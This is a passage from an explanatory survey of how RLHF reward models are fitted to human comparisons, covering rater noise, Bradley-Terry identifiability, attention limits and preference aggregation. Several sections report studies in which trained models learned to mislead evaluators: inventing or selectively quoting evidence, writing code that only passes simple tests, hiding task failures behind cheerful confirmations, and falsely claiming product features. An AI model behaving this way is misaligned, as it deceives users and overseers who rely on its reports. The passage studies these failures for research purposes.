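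Some clicks may express no preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a rater who had scored the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems a harm rating of 100 and an equivalent request in different words a 0. Psychologists and survey researchers have documented such behaviour for sixty years, finding that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

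As a remedy, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating some items and giving less weight to raters who contradict themselves. When they removed the less consistent raters from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. They leave open whether this would produce a better reward model. The more consistent raters also judged content to be more harmful on average, which may be partly because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The raters scored single items on a scale rather than comparing two answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences between two answers when one is clearly better.

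### What an agreement ceiling does and doesn't imply

A reward model can predict raters' choices more accurately than raters agree with each other. It can learn to predict the majority's choice, and a rater is more likely to side with the majority than with another rater picked at random. Suppose that in every pair, 84% of raters prefer the same answer. Two random raters agree if both are in the majority or both are in the minority, which happens with probability $0.84^2 + 0.16^2$, or 73%. A model that always picks the majority's favourite matches a random rater 84% of the time.

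Now suppose instead that raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the others. They still agree 73% of the time, but no model can do better than 73%, because its predictions on the split pairs are coin tosses. In general, if raters agree at rate $a$, the best possible accuracy at predicting a single rater's choices satisfies

$$a \;\le\; \text{best accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

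Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted their own labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy. That figure could therefore be close to the highest accuracy possible or more than ten points below it, and the agreement rate isn't enough to determine which.

Real disagreement seems concentrated on particular items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares language models with people at classifying texts. In the studies where people were reasonably reliable, the models matched a person's label about 89% of the time when two other people had agreed on the label, and 66% when those two had disagreed. Average accuracy can therefore hide near-perfect prediction of easy cases and poor prediction of contested ones.

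The highest accuracy a reward model can reach also depends on what it is tested against. A model could in principle predict the majority's choice every time, even if it can't predict every individual's. A model that is given the chooser's identity can learn that person's tastes, and its accuracy is then limited only by how consistently the person chooses.

None of this shows whether the raters chose correctly. Random clicks do limited damage. Suppose careful raters would choose the better of two answers 88% of the time, which the Bradley-Terry model converts to a score gap of 2. If 30% of all clicks are coin tosses, the better answer wins 77% of the time and the gap shrinks to 1.2, but the better answer still scores higher. An error that most raters share can reverse the order, and collecting more comparisons doesn't correct it.

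### Errors that raters share

In an experiment on shared errors, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of 900 texts, such as news summaries and how-to guides, while another group marked specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

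The team then used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or with great authority, and checked a sample of the results themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in the authoritative answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, partly because the cautious answers were shorter, yet the crowdworkers reported more. The researchers admit that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased. Still, because they varied the tone deliberately, the result is better evidence than a correlation between confidence and approval. It suggests that Answer B's confident tone would make the Lisbon rater less likely to catch a false claim about access.

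Raters also tend to prefer agreeable answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite Sharma and colleagues (2023) as evidence that people approve flawed answers that are sycophantic (that flatter users or echo their views). But they note that Sharma and colleagues explicitly instructed the model in their human studies to deceive, so those studies don't show whether ordinary training makes a model misleading.

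Wen and colleagues tested this by training one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, and having people judge each model's output from before and after training. For the passages, 35 evaluators saw the model's argument and had three minutes per question to decide which of two options was right. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

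| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passages, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model trained on general chatbot comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

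The models' actual correctness barely changed. In the worst case, evaluators did worse than guessing. The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tend to try.

The programming result is weaker evidence about reward models, because the team had too little data to train one and rewarded passing tests instead. The models were also small even for 2024. Evaluators with unlimited time would have caught more, though raters usually work under time limits. Wen and colleagues also tried to remedy the problem with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector had worked almost perfectly on an earlier model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models.

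### Work the rater never sees

The students in that experiment could have run more tests, but sometimes raters have no access to the evidence. If an AI agent books the Lisbon trip through a long series of steps, the rater may see only its final message. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes theoretical work by Lang and colleagues (2024) suggesting that feedback from people who see only part of what a system does can train it to deceive them.

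Suppose bookings succeed 80% of the time, and raters score each message by how likely they think it is that the trip is booked. An agent that reports its failures averages 0.8. An agent that always sends a cheerful confirmation averages 1 if raters believe it, though it books no more trips. Suspicion only partly solves the problem. If raters know that half of all agents hide failures but can't tell which, they should score each confirmation 0.89, the probability that it is true. The agent that hides failures then averages 0.89 and the honest one 0.71, because raters see only the honest agent's failures.

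If raters could look at the booking system, both agents would average 0.8 and neither would gain anything by hiding failures. This works only if raters do look, and a full log of a long task may take hours to read. Raters' attention is limited, and some mathematical models of choice include such a limit.

### Judging before the outcome is known

Even a rater who sees everything the chatbot did has to guess what will happen next. If Answer B is wrong about step-free access, the friend finds out in Lisbon, long after the rater has chosen. Liang and colleagues argue that rewarding immediate ratings encourages a chatbot to raise people's expectations, whether or not their decisions turn out well.

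They tested this mainly with a shopping assistant. A simulated customer, played by a large language model, had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot could see. The customer then bought one or none. It compared two such conversations either immediately after deciding, in the ordinary version, or after learning how the purchase had turned out, in the hindsight version. The team trained small Llama models on 10,000 of these comparisons per task.

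Training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered the real benefit to customers below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on hindsight raised both satisfaction and benefit.

The team then had 200 people use the trained chatbots. Immediately after deciding, they rated the two versions almost equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the ordinary one and 3.69 to the one trained with hindsight. Once buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the average rating fell to 2.65 for the ordinary version but stayed at 3.71 for the hindsight version. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the ordinary version and 23% for the hindsight version. A company that tracked only immediate satisfaction would have missed this difference.

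Hindsight helps because the chatbot's claims don't affect whether the product meets the requirement. A false claim can raise the customer's hopes, but the simulation still shows that the television lacks 8K. According to the team's theoretical analysis, this advantage remains even if the simulation comes from the AI's own imperfect model of the world, provided that model doesn't depend on what the AI told the customer.

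The experiment's main weakness is that the training comparisons came from a language model, not from people. Shopping also suits the method unusually well, because a list of features can be checked against a clear requirement. Simulating what follows from career advice or a comforting message would be much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex situations with several stages will need more elaborate simulations.

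### Training raters to fit the formula

Better information improves a rater's judgement, but the algorithm still has to interpret the rater's choice by assuming a rule that connects what people care about to what they pick. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people follow that rule.

In one study, participants compared routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple grid game, after learning how many points each object and type of terrain was worth. People can judge such routes by the points collected along the way, as is usually assumed, or by how good the decisions were. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins gets a good result from what was probably a bad decision. If raters favor good decisions but the algorithm treats their choices as comparisons of point totals, the resulting reward model will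 misrepresent what they care about.

Showing people the totals that a rule relies on, beside each route, shifted their choices towards that rule. This isn't practical in real projects, where nobody knows the true totals. Training people to use one of the rules (ten participants per group) also shifted their choices. The algorithm then learned the game's rewards better from people trained to judge decisions, but worse from people trained to add up points. When other participants learned a rule in one game and then judged routes in another, those taught to add up points kept doing so. The rule about decisions didn't carry over, perhaps because applying it was tiring. Rewording the question had smaller effects. Asking which route had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices slightly towards adding up points, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no reliable effect.

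The method matters less for ordinary chatbot comparisons, because the two rules largely coincide when a rater judges a single answer. It could matter more for agents that carry out long tasks. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could tell whether training had helped only because they had set the points themselves and could compare them with what the algorithm learned. For travel advice, nobody has a known set of points to compare against. If the assumed rule omits something raters care about, training them to follow it will make their choices easier to fit and the omission harder to notice.

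## What the fitted score determines and what it leaves open

Even with unlimited comparisons from raters who made no mistakes, some questions about the scores would remain open, because very different scores would predict exactly the same choices. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the kind they have would settle its value. Rewards rarely meet that standard, so researchers often use a weaker one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) requires only that infinite data lead to a reward with the same effect on behaviour as the true one. This can be enough because, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains, ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome. Whether the ambiguity is harmless depends on how developers use the scores.

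### What unlimited comparisons would fix

Enough judgements between two answers to the same prompt determine the share of people who choose each. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) treats these shares as the preference information in comparison data. It proves that Bradley-Terry training brings the predicted shares as close to the real ones as the model allows. If the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, the predicted and real shares match exactly for every pair that raters compare. The difference between two answers' scores then equals the logarithm of the ratio of their shares, known as the log odds.

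This conversion depends on an assumption about noise, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) describe in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. The assumption is that each answer has a fixed true score, and that each rater adds a personal bias to each answer's score and picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between the two biases is assumed to follow a logistic distribution. If it followed a normal distribution instead, as in L. L. Thurstone's 1927 model, the same choices would imply different score gaps. A 99% majority implies a gap 4.6 times as large as a 73% majority does under the logistic assumption, but 3.8 times as large under the normal one.

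In principle, the data could show which assumption is right. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, they should choose A over C 88% of the time under one assumption and 89% under the other. Distinguishing the two would take thousands of judgements of the same pair.

Sun and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a reward model only has to rank answers correctly. That is true if a developer draws several answers and keeps the best. It is less true if the developer trains the policy with a penalty for drifting from its starting point, because the sizes of the gaps between scores then determine how far the policy moves.

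Real datasets are far too small to measure gaps one pair at a time. Sun and colleagues contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two AI models. There, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 each on average. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison. A single choice can't determine a gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, without ever reaching a minimum. Only the network's limits and its training on other pairs keep the gap finite, so a fitted gap of 1.7 points between two answers is not a direct measurement of people's preference between them.

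### Scores for different prompts

The loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change it, and the constant can be different for each prompt. If a travel plan scores 3 and a poem written for another prompt scores 1, that doesn't mean the plan is the better answer.

In theory, shifting all the scores for one prompt by the same amount does not affect the policy's training. The shift multiplies the weight of every answer to that prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. It also doesn't change which of several answers to the prompt scores highest. Shifts do cause problems when developers use scores to filter a dataset that covers many prompts, for example by keeping the top 30% of all answers for further training.

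Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested six reward models on this task, using 378 prompts with four answers each that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Choosing 30% of the answers at random would give an average rating of 2.83, and choosing them by their ratings would give 3.73. The reward models' selections averaged 3.20 to 3.33. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score that the same model gave to separately written answers to that prompt. This kept every ranking within a prompt but lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the three models trained only on pairs, the drop was 0.15 to 0.33.

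So these models' scores held useful information about which prompts had better answers, although the pairwise loss did not require it. That information must have come from how the networks generalise. It was also unreliable. On a related dataset, differences between prompts accounted for almost none of the variation in people's ratings, but for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores.

Ratings can supply the average score for each prompt, which pairwise comparisons omit. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models with one of three targets for this average: the correct average rating, the average from another prompt, or no target. At the larger of two sizes, the model with correct averages selected answers rated 0.12 points higher than those selected by the model with no target. The model with no target was slightly better at ranking answers within a prompt (76.1% of pairs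 against 75.3%), so a standard accuracy test would have scored the worse filter higher. The practical benefit remains uncertain, because in a preliminary test, fine-tuning on data filtered by the original scores gave no detectable advantage over fine-tuning on data filtered by the adjusted ones.

Sun and colleagues see no inherent reason to keep comparisons within one prompt, and suggest asking raters to compare answers across prompts. That would put scores for different prompts on a common scale, but it's hard to know what a rater would mean by calling a good poem better than a correct tax calculation.

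### No pass mark, and answers that nothing connects

Because scores can be shifted this way, comparisons don't determine what score is good enough. The better of two useless Lisbon plans can score as high as the better of two excellent ones. An assistant therefore can't learn from comparisons alone when its best answer is too poor to give and it should ask a question or admit uncertainty instead, unless raters also compare answers with those alternatives.

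Developers can choose a threshold by hand, but it may not carry over to new data. In the *Poolwise* experiments, a threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of a dataset kept 26% to 35% in the other half. On a related dataset, the same threshold kept 46% to 60% of the answers for five of the six models.

Even within one prompt, comparisons may not determine how all the answers score relative to each other. Suppose raters compare A with B, and C with D, but never an answer from one pair with an answer from the other. Adding 10 to the scores of A and B doesn't change the predictions for either comparison, but it can change which of the four answers the policy should prefer. If raters also compare B with C, the data determine all the score differences, provided the Bradley-Terry assumption holds. Datasets usually have only one pair for each prompt, so no comparison links a third answer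 written by the policy to either of those two, and its score depends entirely on how the network generalises.

A network can bridge such gaps because answers share features. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) analyses the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of features, and notes that comparisons determine only the weights that affect differences in reward. For example, if both answers in every pair are polite, the data can't determine the weight on politeness, and nobody will notice until training produces a rude answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes from such limits that RLHF can produce useful policies, but that optimising a learned reward isn't the same as measuring people's welfare.

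### When no set of scores fits

This section has so far assumed that the Bradley-Terry model holds. When it fails, as with the labellers who couldn't rank frankness against comfort, training still returns the scores that best predict the labellers' choices, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that these scores therefore depend on which answers the developers sampled for comparison. Two companies could ask the same people about the same prompts but show them different pairs of answers, and arrive at different scores even with unlimited data.

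The way developers choose pairs can also change the size of the gaps when the order is right. A common method is to draw $N$ answers from a language model, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with one of the rest. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what Bradley-Terry training learns from such pairs when the judge never errs. In their cleanest case, the rejected answer is a fresh draw from the same model. The score then depends on how much more often an answer turns up as chosen than as rejected. If any one answer is rare, their result gives

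$$r_y - r_{y'} \approx (N-1)\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}$$

where $F(y)$ is the share of the model's answers that are no better than $y$.

The score gap between an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the 50th is 0.59 with $N = 2$, 1.8 with $N = 4$, and 8.8 with $N = 16$, even though the judge's preferences are identical in all three cases. If both answers start out equally likely and $\beta = 1$, the better one is 1.8 times as likely as the other under the ideal policy with $N = 2$, and about 6,700 times as likely with $N = 16$. The gap also depends on which model wrote the answers. If the same two answers fall at the 30th and 10th percentiles of a stronger model's output, the gap with $N = 4$ rises from 1.8 to 3.3.

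In practice, the rejected answer usually comes from the same batch as the chosen one. When it does, it is always worse, so widening the gaps between scores always lowers the loss. No set of finite scores therefore minimizes the loss, and the result depends on the network's built-in limits. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this result approaches the cleaner case as $N$ grows.

A larger $N$ makes each pair more clear-cut but leaves fewer comparisons between middling answers. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, scores learned with $N = 2$ were up to ten percentage points more accurate than those learned with $N = 8$, though larger values did better when pairs were scarce. With real prompts and an existing reward model as the judge, 2,048 pairs at $N = 16$ worked as well as 8,192 pairs at $N = 2$, and small $N$ never did better than large $N$. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large $N$ when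 labels are expensive and a small one when they are cheap. This advice is sensible for ranking answers correctly, but following it makes the gaps between a company's scores depend partly on its labelling budget.

### Close pairs and hidden differences

Raters can also split evenly for two very different reasons. The answers may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, builds a model of choice around this distinction. Each answer has a "deliberative reward" $R$, meaning how good the rater would judge it after taking in everything relevant. The log odds of choosing answer $i$ over answer $j$ are

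$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + a_{ij}(R_i - R_j)$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is a nonnegative attention multiplier, and $\eta_{ij}$ is a default, such as a habit of picking the first answer or a liking for a familiar format. The multiplier is smaller when the relevant information takes more effort to gather. Xing presents the formula as motivated by, but not derived from, the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people gather information only as far as the benefit justifies the effort.

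A split of 52 to 48 has log odds of 0.08. With no default, a multiplier of 1 implies a true gap of 0.08, so the choice hardly matters, while a multiplier of 0.02 implies a true gap of 4. Bradley-Terry training gives both pairs the same small difference in score. Safety researchers worry more about the second kind of pair, because it includes fluent answers with subtle, serious flaws. An everyday example is a rater who can't tell that the step-free access in one Lisbon plan is made up.

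If the multiplier were the same for every pair and there were no defaults, limited attention would do little harm, since every gap in score would shrink by the same factor. If the multiplier varies between pairs, there may be no scores that fit. Xing gives an exact test, which is that scores can reproduce the choices if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared answers. The sum must be zero because differences in score cancel around a cycle, as in $(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$.

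Xing's main example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and no defaults. The symbol $\varepsilon$ stands for a small positive number.

| Pair | True gap | Attention $a$ | Log odds of the choices | Fitted gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 1 | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $-\tfrac{2}{3}\varepsilon$ |
| A over C | 2 | $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon$ |
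| B over C | 1 | $5\varepsilon$ | $5\varepsilon$ | $\tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon$ |

Most raters choose the better answer in every pair. But adding the log odds from A to B to C and back to A gives $\varepsilon + 5\varepsilon - \varepsilon = 5\varepsilon$, not zero, so no scores fit exactly. To find the best-fitting scores, set C's score to 0 and suppose that raters judge each pair equally often. For small $\varepsilon$, each answer's fitted score gaps must have the same sum as its log odds. For A this gives $(r_A - r_B) + r_A = 2\varepsilon$, and for B it gives $(r_B - r_A) + r_B = 4\varepsilon$. The solution is $r_A = \tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon$ and $r_B = \tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon$. The reward model ranks B above A, although A is the best answer and most raters prefer it to both B and C.

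If $\varepsilon$ is 0.4, A wins 60% of the choices against B and 60% against C, while B wins 40% against A and 88% against C. When every pair appears equally often, Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by their average share of wins, which is 60% for A and 64% for B. B scores higher because raters can easily see its advantage over C. The order also depends on how often each pair appears. In the small-$\varepsilon$ approximation, A would score highest if raters judged A against B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

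In this example, attention is ten times as high when B is compared with C as when A is compared with C. With the other two pairs unchanged, B overtakes A once that ratio exceeds six. It is unknown whether real multipliers vary that much between answers to one prompt. Passing the test also wouldn't prove that the scores are sound. If raters consistently favour a familiar format, each answer gains a fixed bonus for its format, and the log odds still cancel round every loop. The scores then fit perfectly but combine quality with format bias.

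### Why more labels don't separate them

Xing proves that even a richer model can't estimate reward and attention together from choices alone. Any rewards, even the true ones in reverse order, reproduce the choices exactly with any multipliers $a_{ij}$ if each default is set to $\eta_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - a_{ij}(R_i - R_j)$. If defaults are zero, the rewards must agree with the majority on each pair, but the gaps between them can be any size, because a larger gap with a smaller multiplier gives the same log odds.

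The proof is easy because the model allows a separate default and multiplier for every pair, and with that much freedom it can fit anything. With stronger assumptions, for instance that each rater pays the same attention to every pair, we could learn more from the same choices. But those assumptions would have to come from outside the comparisons, and Xing argues that neither a bigger network nor a larger dataset would provide them.

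Even if the multiplier is known and there is no default, low attention is expensive. Suppose one answer is better by $\delta$ and the task is only to find out which. To keep the chance of error at or below $p$, the number of labels $n$ must satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{4(1-2p)^2}{a^2\delta^2}$$

With a true gap of 1 and a permitted error of 5%, an attention multiplier of 0.1 requires at least 324 labels, and one of 0.01 at least 32,400. Cutting attention to a tenth multiplies the minimum by a hundred. If attention is zero, no number of labels is enough.

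When raters split evenly on a pair because none of them can see the difference, each new label is close to a coin toss. Giving raters more time, or tools for checking claims, would then help more than hiring more raters. This goes against a common rule for choosing what to label next, which is to collect more judgements of evenly split pairs because they are the most informative under the standard model.

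### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for cycles in 57,477 Chatbot Arena comparisons between 64 language models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the data, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Xing then split the log odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that they can't. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured by weighted squares.

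Chance alone produces some cycles. Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from a fitted Bradley-Terry model, and on average 2.5% of the results were cyclic. Few simulated sets had a cyclic share as high as the real votes did ($p = 0.008$). This suggests that no single score per model fully explains these votes, but the evidence is not overwhelming. The result held when Xing changed the minimum to 50 votes per pair ($p = 0.046$) or 200 ($p = 0.008$). Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened it to $p = 0.06$, and also including sparsely compared pairs made it disappear.

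One score per model predicts very well which model Arena voters prefer. Using a single score lost 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after allowing for sampling noise, when a choice can carry up to one bit. Losing 0.0013 bits is like predicting an even split when the true share is 52%.

The test provides much less evidence about attention. The votes pool many people and prompts, and pooling can create cycles even if every voter is consistent. The platform also chose which models to pair. Cycles were most common for coding prompts, where judging is arguably hardest, but that result could easily be chance ($p = 0.088$), and there was no excess of cycles for mathematics. Each score also describes a whole model rather than its answer to one prompt, so hidden flaws in particular answers may average out. A small loss in bits can't rule out such flaws, because when raters split evenly on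 a pair, a small gap in score predicts their votes well, however large the true difference. Although the Arena result is good evidence that scores can predict choices, it provides almost no evidence that they measure value.

### Adding a fixed scale

More informative labels can remove some of the ambiguity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) starts from a reward model that gives each answer two numbers, an average quality and a spread that represents disagreement. A standard reward model can show disagreement only by moving two scores closer together. The spread helps in principle, but pairwise comparisons alone can't determine both numbers, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged.

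Their remedy is to add two labels to individual answers, one for whether the answer clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and 84% of people think an answer clears the low bar while 50% think it clears the high one. On a bell curve, these figures imply an average of 1 and a spread of 1. If the first figure is 69% instead, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2. Two bars are enough to recover the average and the spread for every answer, and they also give the scale a pass mark.

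The method outperformed its rivals on four datasets with many split votes, and also when the team used the scores to train or filter a policy. But the anchor labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. The team set the bars at fixed percentiles of those scores, so an answer cleared the high bar by ranking near the top of another model's scores, whether or not anyone would consider it good enough. Each answer also got a single yes or no for each bar, while the theory requires the share of people who would say yes. The network has to infer that share from similar answers. Human labels with a clear meaning ("I would send this to a friend who uses a wheelchair") would fit the theory better, but they would have to be collected.

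### Recording how strong a preference is

Another option is to measure how strongly people prefer the answer they choose. This can help determine how far apart the answers' scores should be, and also how to rank answers that nobody compared. If someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, then B is probably better than C.

Response time is an appealing measure because it requires no extra effort from raters. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, with the true difference known exactly. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and by how much, but almost none about the size of the difference alone. Response time carried 0.035 bits per choice about that size. The average time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences.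 The same true difference also shifted some people's log odds six times as much as others', which is direct evidence that a multiplier like $a$ varies between people.

Unlike tilted bars, the responses that raters compare can have hidden flaws. A rater who overlooks a false claim about step-free access may choose as quickly as one who sees an obvious difference, and that speed would then be mistaken for a strong preference.

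*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested several measures of preference strength on real comparisons of AI answers. Its method ranks comparisons from strongest to weakest within a group, such as those from one rater, and trains the reward model to give the stronger ones larger score gaps. Using only the order within a group avoids treating a slow reader as someone with weak preferences. In simulations, the method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training while using 61% to 83% of the data.

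The real data came from 227 crowdworkers, with four judgements of each pair. Response times didn't help, perhaps because they included time the raters spent filling in other fields. Ratings of "slight" or "clear" preference raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Agreement among the four raters helped most, raising accuracy by 3.0 points. Training that used it matched ordinary training on that test with about 30% fewer pairs.

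Measuring agreement requires several raters for each pair. Agreement also isn't quite the same as strength of preference, since people can be unanimous about something as trivial as a spelling mistake. Kaufmann and colleagues show that agreement helps a reward model choose correctly on new pairs, but not that larger score gaps correspond to stronger preferences in any one person.

### Planning for every score that fits

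When better data aren't available, a developer can still account for the ambiguity. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) considers all the rewards that the feedback allows and chooses the option whose worst result under any of them is least bad. Most methods instead pick one of these rewards arbitrarily and treat it as the true one.

Suppose the feedback shows only that one plan is better than another by 1 to 5 points. An ordinary method might return 1 or 5, and could then be wrong by 4. Estimating 3 limits the error to 2. This remaining worst-case error measures how uninformative the feedback is for the task. If the task requires an error of at most 1, the developer knows before deployment that the feedback isn't good enough. The same feedback may be enough for another purpose, such as deciding which plan is better.

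Their algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another, and they illustrate it with a small proof-of-concept experiment, so it is far from ready to train a language model. Worst-case planning would also be extremely cautious if applied strictly to chatbot answers. An answer that no comparison connects to the others could be as bad as the scale allows, so the planner would avoid it whenever a known answer was acceptable. The KL penalty in ordinary RLHF is a cruder form of this caution, because it penalizes departures that raters have compared many times as much as those they have never seen.

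## How many people's choices become one score

A reward model is usually trained on many people's choices, without data on who made each one. It gives each answer a single score even when those people disagree. Developers rarely pick the rule for combining conflicting choices into that score. The rule follows from the Bradley-Terry loss and from who happened to supply the comparisons.

### Whose choices are in the data

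The loss sums over comparisons rather than people, so someone who labels a hundred times as many pairs has a hundred times the weight. About 20 crowdworkers produced most of Anthropic's early data in 2022, so they largely determined the early scores. The contractors in OpenAI's study of the same year were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* concludes that a policy trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group follows an implicit rule for combining preferences rather than the preferences of society.

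Kirk and colleagues' PRISM dataset, released in 2024, links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The ratings come from live conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models, and the dataset includes samples meant to match the populations of Britain and the United States. The team concentrated on controversial and value-laden topics, where they expected people to disagree, so PRISM is a poor guide to how often people disagree about ordinary requests. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, cite it among the evidence that ideas of correct behaviour differ across backgrounds and cultures. They also grant that pooling people's choices has worked well on tasks where raters mostly agree. Recruiting a broader group changes whose choices are pooled, but the loss still combines them in the same way.

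### The voting rule inside the loss

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses an example of five people ranking three colours to show what reward modelling does with a divided group. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

The Borda count is a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Suppose two people rank red first, green second and blue last, while three people rank blue first, red second and green last. Red gets two points from each of the first two people and one from each of the other three, for a total of 7. Blue gets 6 and green gets 2. Red wins, even though three of the five people rank blue first.

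Bradley-Terry training also puts red on top. If everyone judges every pair, the best-fitting scores are 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green, and they predict these choices:

| Pair | Actual share | Predicted share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue over red | 60% | 42% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The fitted model predicts that a majority prefers red to blue, when a majority actually prefers blue, and more data of the same kind wouldn't fix this. At the best fit, each option's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins. Red's actual shares are 40% against blue and 100% against green, and its predicted shares of 58% and 82% have the same total. Against a given set of rivals, a higher score always means more predicted wins, so the options with more actual wins must have the higher scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality between predicted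 and actual wins to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament players. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result about scores to RLHF.

When people choose only between red and blue, blue wins 60 to 40. Adding green puts red ahead of blue, even though nobody likes green best, because everyone prefers red to green and those wins raise red's score.

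Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Suppose red is replaced with four shades that people can't tell apart, so that each beats another half the time. Each shade now wins 58% of its comparisons on average and blue still wins 60%, so blue ranks first again, although no one's preferences have changed. Language models often produce such duplicates, since one answer can be paraphrased in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. The repair works, but someone has to decide first which answers count as close.

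Red may still be a reasonable choice, since nobody ranks it last, while two people in five rank blue last. The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes. That has some merit for a chatbot with a billion users, though the usual complaint is that it rewards blandness.

It also lets people gain by lying about their rankings. If the three people who like blue had claimed to rank green second and red last, blue would have won with 6 points, against 5 for green and 4 for red. Hired raters seldom know which other answers are in the pool or how others will vote, so this is a bigger concern when an organised group of users supplies the feedback.

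These results assume that each answer can have any score. A real network computes its scores from shared features, so they may contradict even unanimous choices. Suppose scores had to be proportional to length, and everyone preferred two sentences to one but two paragraphs to two pages. Any such score gets one of these comparisons wrong, and training will get the first wrong because the difference in length is smaller. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues that such failures can occur whenever the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and later work extends the proof to richer families of scoring functions. A large network has far more flexibility to avoid these failures.

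### What the reward model can't see

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is the obvious example, but the instructions she was given and lapses of attention also count.

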